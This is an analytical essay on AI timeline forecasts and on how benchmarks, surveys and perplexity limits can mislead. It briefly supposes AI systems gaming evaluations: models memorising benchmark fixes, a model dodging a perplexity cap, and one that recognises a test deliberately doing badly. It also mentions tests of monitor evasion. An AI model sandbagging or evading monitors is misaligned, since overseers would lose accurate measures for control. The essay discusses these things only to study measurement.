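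The median time to cross several gaps in sequence can be longer than the sum of their medians. Suppose three gaps remain, each with a median of one year and an 80% range from three months to four years. If the gaps are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution, the lopsided curve that timeline models often use, the median total is about four years rather than three. The total is longer because a gap can take at most one year less than its median but can easily take three years more. The chance of crossing all three within three years is only about one in three.

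The estimate also changes if the gaps are linked, since a chip shortage, for example, might lengthen all three at once. If the gaps were always long or short together, the median total would be exactly three years, but the 80% range would stretch from nine months to 12 years, compared with under two years to a little over ten for independent gaps.

The same lopsided curve puts the most likely date before the median. The most likely time for one of these gaps to close is about four months in, but there is a 50% chance that it takes more than a year. A headline that gives only the most likely year can therefore make a forecast sound earlier than it is.

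### From a benchmark to a superhuman coder

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of this kind, was published in April 2025. It tells a detailed story in which an AI company automates coding and goes on to build superintelligence, all in 2027. Many readers took the title as a prediction of the date. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

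*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the first stage, a "superhuman coder", will arrive. A company has one when 5% of its computing power could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The definition doesn't require the agents to decide which experiments are worth running.

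Their simpler method extends the trend in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that AI can complete. In March 2025 the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, and they estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months. They then guessed what horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was six weeks of work, and Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. At that rate of doubling, the horizon reaches six weeks in late 2028, after about ten doublings, or 45 months. It reaches ten years in spring 2031, after just over 16 doublings.

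Neither of those dates is in 2027. Much of the difference comes from the shape of the curve, because Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. In that case ten doublings take 29 months and end in August 2027, and 16 take about three years. (The full model also adds about four months to make the coder fast and cheap enough, subtracts about one because companies have better models than they sell, and lets AI speed up its own development.)

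METR's latest results suggest a horizon of about one working week in November 2026. The table repeats the same calculation from that starting point, using both the recent doubling time of 3.6 months and METR's average since 2019 of about 6.4 months.

| Horizon required | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 6.4 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | July 2027 | December 2027 |
| One year | July 2028 | Late 2029 |
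| Ten years | July 2029 | September 2031 |
| 1,200 years | August 2031 | May 2035 |

If the working-week horizon is measured at 50% success but the coder must succeed 80% of the time, the dates move about eight months later in the first column and 15 months later in the second. Exponential growth makes even an absurd requirement appear close, so an extrapolation like this can seem much more certain than the guess it is based on.

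Lifland put more weight on the other method, which starts from a benchmark. RE-Bench is a set of machine learning research problems, and he and Jurkovic counted it as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human would average in eight hours. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores put that in 2026. They then listed what such a system would still lack and estimated how long each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same. These are the medians in months:

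| What the AI still has to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish projects that take people a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handle very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from vague instructions, without automatic tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Manage several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learn skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Become fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
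| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Simple sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simple sum understates the median total for the reason given above, but by less than in the three-gap example because the model assumes the gaps are correlated. The resulting median dates for a superhuman coder were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Most of the disagreement between Lifland and FutureSearch comes from the rows for large codebases, vague instructions and "anything else".

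Lifland's gaps add up to three and a half years, starting from the saturation of a benchmark, which he expected around 2026 or later. His median was still December 2028, because the model assumes that AI will speed up AI research along the way.

### Why AI research became the central milestone

An AI that does AI research might bring every later milestone forward, while one that can do the laundry or pass the bar exam doesn't make the next milestone arrive much sooner. Sarma and colleagues say the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability is how much AI is speeding up AI research.

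Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would speed up progress in algorithms by a factor of 8.5. He and Jurkovic assumed that algorithms account for half of AI progress and computing power for the other half. Overall progress would then be 0.5 × 8.5 + 0.5, or 4.75, times as fast as before, so a gap between milestones that would have taken a year would take about two and a half months.

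The speed-up also begins before the superhuman coder arrives, so the model has to interpolate the values between now and then. If AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and will eventually make it 8.5 times as fast, the halfway value should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06 because it didn't subtract 1 before interpolating. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the bug in December 2025 and estimated that it had moved the median by about nine months.

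Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the next generation of AI takes a year to develop, and each generation makes research 1.5 times faster. If every generation is equally hard to develop, the next four take 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months, or 29 months in total, compared with 48 without the speedup. But if each generation is 1.5 times harder to develop than the last, the speedup is cancelled out and each still takes a year. Erdil and Kokotajlo's debate about a "software-only singularity" is largely about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

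### One model, four stages

In December 2025 the forecasting group behind *AI 2027* replaced both methods with a single model, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes. Its main stages are:

- **Automated Coder.** The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world without AI.
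- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the group's version of AGI.
- **Artificial superintelligence.** AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, in large part because its developers had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point. Their forecasts then moved earlier again during 2026. These medians for the Automated Coder come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*:

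| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

METR's revised set of tasks was one reason for the April change. By August the group trusted time horizons less, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. It instead gave the most weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

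A simple version of the uplift method uses only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

The first number is the weak point. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 puts the Automated Coder in spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 puts it in September 2027.

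The group also extrapolated from AI companies' revenue, and all three approaches gave similar dates. This agreement made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, but it is modest evidence because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but might still have favoured numbers that fitted their existing views.

Kokotajlo and Lifland ran the same model but still disagreed. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ended in April 2030, while Lifland's ended in October 2070. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland attributes the disagreement to different intuitions as well as different inputs. Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents will lead to an Automated Coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels that it will take longer. When a reader pointed out in the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that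 the two had not converged, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

### The update of November 2026

Less than three months later, the forecasts moved again, mainly because METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

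The twofold estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

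*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger speedup in research labour. Training compute did not grow any faster, so all of the acceleration had to come from algorithms, which means they improved perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is a tenfold speedup in labour.

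Anthropic's staff informally report about 12, which is consistent with this result. But the calculation is also a chain of estimates, and the squaring magnifies any error. If algorithms improved only 1.5 times as fast, the result before the last adjustment would be 1.5 squared, or 2.25.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which produce the earliest dates, their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

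| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that researchers report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
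| Keep only the simulated futures that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had the shortest timeline in the group, and his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was the end of 2028.

The results in the table agree partly because they share evidence, most of it from one company. The last method calls for particular caution because it discards more than 96% of the model's simulated futures and bases its conclusions about 2027 on the rest. An observation this unlikely under the model is evidence that progress is fast, but also that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues accept this and looked for the mistake, but reached no firm conclusion.

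Others were already moving in the same direction in 2026, but by less. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%.

### OpenAI sets itself two dates

AI companies also use research automation as a milestone. In an October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman said it was plausible that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

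On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal, by its own measurements. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its evidence was mostly about how its researchers now work. They use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, contribute code faster and run more experiments. The agents now take on harder tasks and succeed more often. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale or deploy a system. Three weeks later, at OpenAI's developer conference, Altman said, "We now have an AI research intern" (quoted in Constantin, 2026).

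The claim is believable, since METR's results also suggest that AI can finish multi-day tasks. But OpenAI set and defined the goal, then judged for itself whether it had met it. Altman didn't specify a test in 2025. A real intern also learns over the summer and sometimes recognizes that an assignment is a bad idea. More code and more experiments don't necessarily mean better research, and OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures.

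The goal for March 2028 has the same weakness. OpenAI describes an automated researcher that works "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much supervision it would need or how much progress it would make. This is a weaker milestone than the Superhuman AI Researcher, which would be worth more to a company than all of its human researchers. The AI Futures Project now expects the harder milestone to arrive before OpenAI's target date for the easier one.

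Anthropic has tied a milestone of this kind to its safety rules. As Cotra describes it, the company reaches the threshold when progress, plausibly because of AI, runs at twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

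### Assumed curves, guessed gaps and missing steps

The most technical objection to the 2025 forecast is that the choice of curve matters much more than the data in the version of the model where each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, any number of doublings fits within 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite by the end of 2028, even if it starts at one second instead of 15 minutes.

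Lifland replied that the starting point and the curve aren't independent, because the case for accelerating doublings is stronger at longer horizons, so someone who starts from one second should give the accelerating curve a lower probability. In May 2025 he changed the model so that this probability grows with the horizon, which delayed the median by five months. A better treatment of diminishing returns in research delayed it by another 13. With some smaller changes, his median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 under the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 under the benchmark method. A model whose forecast moves by more than a year within a month of publication can't support a precise date, though its developers deserve credit for showing how much each change mattered.

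The forecast also depends on which tasks a model uses to measure the horizon. Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. AI might meet Lifland's ten-year requirement on such tasks while still needing a person to decide what to build.

A simpler complaint about the gap estimates is that people made them up. Lifland and Jurkovic admit that their forecast relies substantially on intuition, and argue that there isn't enough evidence to do without it. One critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* argues that this way of forecasting has a bad record, because people discover new gaps once AI crosses the original ones. The reply there is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from what a superhuman coder needs, but that chess is a fair example of the problem. The row for "anything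 else" is meant to allow for undiscovered gaps. FutureSearch's estimate for that row is almost three times as long as Lifland's, and no data can show who is right until the other gaps have closed.

Timeline models may leave out some steps. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, the FutureSearch forecasters point out that even a narrow assignment, such as making one piece of code run faster, involves choosing an approach, dividing the work among a team of agents and putting the pieces back together. The forecasters also moved their overall date about a year later to allow for events outside the model, such as government intervention, a war over Taiwan or trouble at a leading company. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has deliberately left such events out. Its dates now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a forecast of what will actually happen would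 be somewhat later.

Other steps may be unnecessary. The model puts fully automated coding before superhuman research. But AI Futures Project reports preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, on tasks with checkable answers, while companies still employed human coders. Halstead took this as a sign that automated coding was closer too. It could also mean that research can speed up greatly before anyone automates the last awkward parts of programming, in which case waiting for the Automated Coder would be a mistake.

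A reader raised the related problem that however much uplift AI gives programmers, a company can't fire them all if AI produces nothing without them. One of the forecasters replied in comments on the AI Futures Project blog that AI will gradually take over more of the work until it does all of it, so uplift is a fair measure of how close AI is to that point. The reader was not fully convinced, because implementing a component that a programmer has planned is different from planning it for a manager who can't code.

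Sarma and colleagues want people outside these groups to test such models as thoroughly as climate or economic models are tested. The testers would challenge the main assumptions, vary the inputs and compare the predictions with events.

### How the dated predictions have fared

The AI Futures Project has begun the last of those tasks itself. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what happened. They found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario took about 18 months. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Using newer data, the group raised its estimate of the pace to about 75% in July 2026, and to between 70% and 90% in August, depending on the method. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

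For early 2026, the scenario predicted that AI would automate much routine coding, which the forecasters consider very accurate. It also put Chinese AI about six months behind the best American models, and they estimate the actual gap at about seven months. Its predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a high priority, but there is no sign that this has happened. The leading company also secures itself against major criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, which Anthropic and OpenAI probably haven't managed.

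The forecasters' largest numerical error was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI. They suspected that they had chosen a poor survey question, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. When a reader challenged this, one of them conceded that people who know nothing else should trust the survey over the forecasters' impressions.

This pattern is older than *AI 2027*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, and finds that its technical forecasts held up while most of its political and cultural ones did not. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves and then turn into agents. Nardo worries that politics and economics increasingly determine what happens with AI, so the forecasters' good technical record covers a shrinking part of what needs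 to be forecast.

The grades also depend on what the graders measure. In August, an average of many quantities over more than a year showed progress behind the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7-fold acceleration put AI research five months ahead of it, but this calculation compares a single quantity at a single time, and that quantity is hard to measure even inside a company. The baseline had also changed by August, because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began.

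The forecast for 2027 will be easier to grade. If no company has a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of that year, every forecaster in the group will have called something likely that didn't happen. However, the forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the same update urges companies to pause or slow down. If they do, the forecast can't be tested.

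## How can tracking milestones mislead?

The forecasts for 2027 rely on benchmark scores, surveys and reports from inside AI companies. Any distortion in those inputs affects the predicted date, however carefully the forecasting model is built. Some distortions make AI look more capable than it is and others hide real progress, so forecasters can't correct for them by discounting every score by the same amount.

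### Training for the test

Once people reward a score, developers work to raise it, and it becomes a worse guide to the ability it was meant to measure. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. An example is SWE-bench Verified, which was a standard measure of AI programming for about 18 months.

In the test, a model gets a real bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before anyone addressed it. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. To build this version, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from the original benchmark in 2024, with three engineers on each problem, and kept 500.

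In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised other developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test was limiting progress. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that its o3 model couldn't reliably solve, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One problem's hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and another's checked for fixes to three bugs when the description covered only one.

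About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, so a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score roughly 84%. The AI Digest survey's forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than that, so the seemingly disappointing progress in programming was probably due in part to faults in the test.

The models did, however, have prior knowledge of some problems, because the projects are public and their fixes end up in training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could recite some of the original fixes or details of the problems. Google's model did this for one problem given only its ID. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that were almost impossible to solve fairly. Those problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, about as much as the field had gained over the previous six months. This doesn't prove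 that the gain came from memory, but it makes the last few points nearly useless as evidence. Nobody could tell from the score how much faulty tests understated the models' ability or how much leaks overstated it.

OpenAI recommended a different test, SWE-bench Pro, on which leaks were rarer and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from the coding company Cognition, describes a benchmark that tests whether the people who maintain a project would accept the AI's work. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's checklist that includes style and the project's conventions. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In a comparison that Anthropic published the next month, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%.

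Developers can train for this test too, but learning what maintainers want is more useful than learning the name of a missing function. The main drawback is that 100 tasks, at 40 hours each, take one person about two years of work, and the test may not stay useful for much longer than that. An Anthropic article reposted by 53AI reports that the success rate on a benchmark for reproducing research results rose from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later.

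The best remedy for leaked and saturated tests is to keep the questions private and plan to replace them. Running the old and new tests side by side for a while helps preserve the trend. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index similarly puts many benchmarks on one scale. This deals with saturation, but the index will still be too high if the tests have leaked.

### What is easy to score gets counted

Benchmarks have to be quick and cheap to score, which favours tasks that are short, digital and self-contained. These are also the easiest tasks for developers to train models on, so people tend to track the tasks on which AI improves fastest.

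Suppose a computer can check 40% of the work in some job, and a benchmark tests only that part. Over a year, AI's success rate rises from 50% to 90% on the checkable work and from 10% to 15% on the rest. The benchmark shows a gain of 40 percentage points, but the gain across the whole job is only 19.

METR measured a gap of this kind in August 2025, when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. None of it was ready to merge, because of problems such as missing documentation and inadequate tests. The model is now old and the sample was small, but in November 2026 METR still found much weaker results on open-ended tasks than on tasks with clear answers. Physical work gets even less attention, because testing a household robot requires the robot, a house and an observer.

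Evaluators can correct for this by sampling tasks from people's actual work and having people grade the results. OpenAI's GDPval comes close to this. Experts in various fields write its tasks privately, and trained reviewers judge each answer as a whole. OpenAI concedes that this takes a lot of resources. Evaluators with fewer resources can have people grade a small random sample of the answers that passed an automatic test, then publish both the automatic and human pass rates.

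Outsiders also can't tell from public benchmarks how much AI is speeding up work inside an AI company, which may be the most important thing to know. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that companies could publish: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations check its own figures, which matters because a company has obvious reasons to prefer some results to others.

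### Firsts, failures and sudden jumps

Companies announce the first time their AI does something but seldom announce failed attempts. Suppose people give an AI 50 open problems one year and it solves 2% of them. The next year they give it 500 and it solves 3%. Newspapers could report one success in the first year and 15 in the second, though the success rate rose by only half.

OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 are more informative than most announcements because we know how many problems the model attempted. Successes can also go unnoticed, which may be why Planned Obsolescence's prediction about a children's party couldn't be settled. A good way to address both unreported failures and unnoticed successes is to register attempts in advance, as medical journals require for clinical trials, and report all of them.

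Even when nobody hides any failures, a milestone with a pass mark can make steady progress look like a leap. Imagine a task with 20 steps, all of which have to go right. Each year AI halves its chance of failing at any one step:

| Year | Chance of failing at each step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% |
| 3 | 5% | 36% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 78% |

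If the milestone is finishing the task at least half the time, AI fails for three years and passes in the fourth. It improves at the same rate every year, but commentators might call year four a breakthrough. Anyone tracking failures per step could have predicted the pass.

Some jumps in performance remain even after switching to a more gradual measure. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On certain tasks, the models did no better than random guessing until their prediction passed a particular level, and then they improved, even under scoring rules that give partial credit. So it makes sense to publish a gradual measure next to every pass mark, but that measure may not always give warning of a jump.

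### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed using that kind of measurement as a trigger. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to set shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures the result of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The published figures are for log-perplexity, also called loss:

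> loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A language model's loss is lower when it gives the right token a higher probability, and a model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability on the right token rose from 37% to more than 45%.

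Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He wants developers to agree on a limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

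Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits that could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

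Perplexity has advantages over an exam. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that it has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. Evaluators can test a model on text written after its training ended, which it cannot have memorised. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also prefers perplexity to a limit on computing power alone, because much recent progress has come from using that power more efficiently.

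Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees several drawbacks to using it as a limit. The main one is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Faisal (2026) gives the figures behind this objection in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

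| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Perplexity can also mislead people who only want to track progress. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came nearly three years later. Someone who tracked only those scores would have concluded that AI had stalled, even though models learned to reason at length during that period.

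In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a cap would slow AI down by comparing 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, the capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the rate of progress, with progress plausibly continuing at 35% to 75% of its uncapped speed. Companies under a cap would presumably put more effort into reinforcement learning, so the real slowdown could be smaller. Kaplan worries about that shift because reinforcement learning brings its own alignment problems.

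A cap also gives companies an incentive to cheat by scoring badly, whereas they normally want a good score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any word containing a Z. Auditors would catch this trick but might miss a subtler one.

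Companies can also get different scores without cheating, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120, but one splits it into 120 tokens and the other into 160. Their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.75, so only the second falls below a limit of 0.8. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. In tests on 19 models, *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* found that such differences could change perplexity by up to 21.6%. This problem is fairly easy to fix by dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens and testing every model on the same text.

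Deciding where to put the limit is harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. A limit of 0.7 would therefore be a guess about where danger begins. Such a limit may still be better than none, but unlike OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity, it doesn't directly describe a dangerous ability.

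Kaplan supports sharing loss data but would replace the single cap with three measures: a capability score taken after all training is finished, a test of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This change would have caught o3. However, a capability score is built from benchmarks, so it has the same problems with leaks and faulty tests that SWE-bench Verified had. A model that recognises a test might also deliberately do badly on it.

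The two sides disagree less than "speed limit" headlines suggest. Pachocki also asked for other measurements, and Kaplan doesn't want to discard loss. Larsen and colleagues would accept a perplexity limit, though it is incomplete, if a reasonable third party enforced it. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods during the pause. If the limit were then lifted or broken, AI could very quickly catch up to where it would have been without the limit. They would therefore also limit research into those methods. Using several measures together, with outside auditors, seems the best way to make up for each measure's weaknesses, but it gives companies more to argue about.

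### Can a map speed up the journey?

Cremer and Whittlestone worry that a map of milestones could speed up the work it is meant to monitor. The milestones they call canaries are abilities that make many others possible, so a list of them also shows an ambitious laboratory what to work on next. Steve Newman, however, counts focusing effort on key problems as a reason to set milestones.

A company may also organise its work around a public milestone. OpenAI declared its research intern finished on the schedule Altman had announced, but we can't tell whether the announcement sped up the work, because OpenAI already had strong reasons to automate research. Publishing measurements can help competitors too. Pachocki acknowledges that releasing OpenAI's perplexity scores gives rivals a clearer picture of its position, but says the need for shared safety measures outweighs this.

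Publishing a map of milestones probably does little to speed up AI development in most cases. The limitations on Cremer's list came largely from people who already worked in AI, so AI companies were unlikely to learn much from it. A precise test with a prize, a leaderboard and a ready-made scoring program is riskier because it gives developers something to train on. People who want a warning without speeding up development can publish what they are watching for but keep the test private. They can also set public milestones for oversight, since publicity might speed up the search for better ways to monitor AI.

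### Flawed measures or unaided impressions?

Without milestones, people would have to judge AI progress from demonstrations, personal experience and friends' opinions, which can be wrong by a wide margin. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

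The tools have improved a lot since then, so we can learn little from the result about what AI does for programmers now. It is still good evidence that skilled people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work, even right after doing it. The programming benchmarks of the time would have misled them too, because AI already did well on those. Timing the actual work corrected the mistake, which supports careful measurement more than benchmarks.

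Measures can also reveal changes in the pace of progress that are hard to judge from using successive models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change occurring in April 2024. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, and the acceleration roughly coincided with a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which works best on such tasks.

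The best argument for written milestones is that other people can check them for mistakes, which they can't do with a feeling that AI has slowed down. OpenAI's engineers found that 59.4% of the problems they audited were faulty because they could inspect the problems, tests and original fixes. To test how much the scores improve forecasts, researchers could give them to one group of forecasters and let another group only use the models, then compare how well each group predicts AI's performance on real work a year later.
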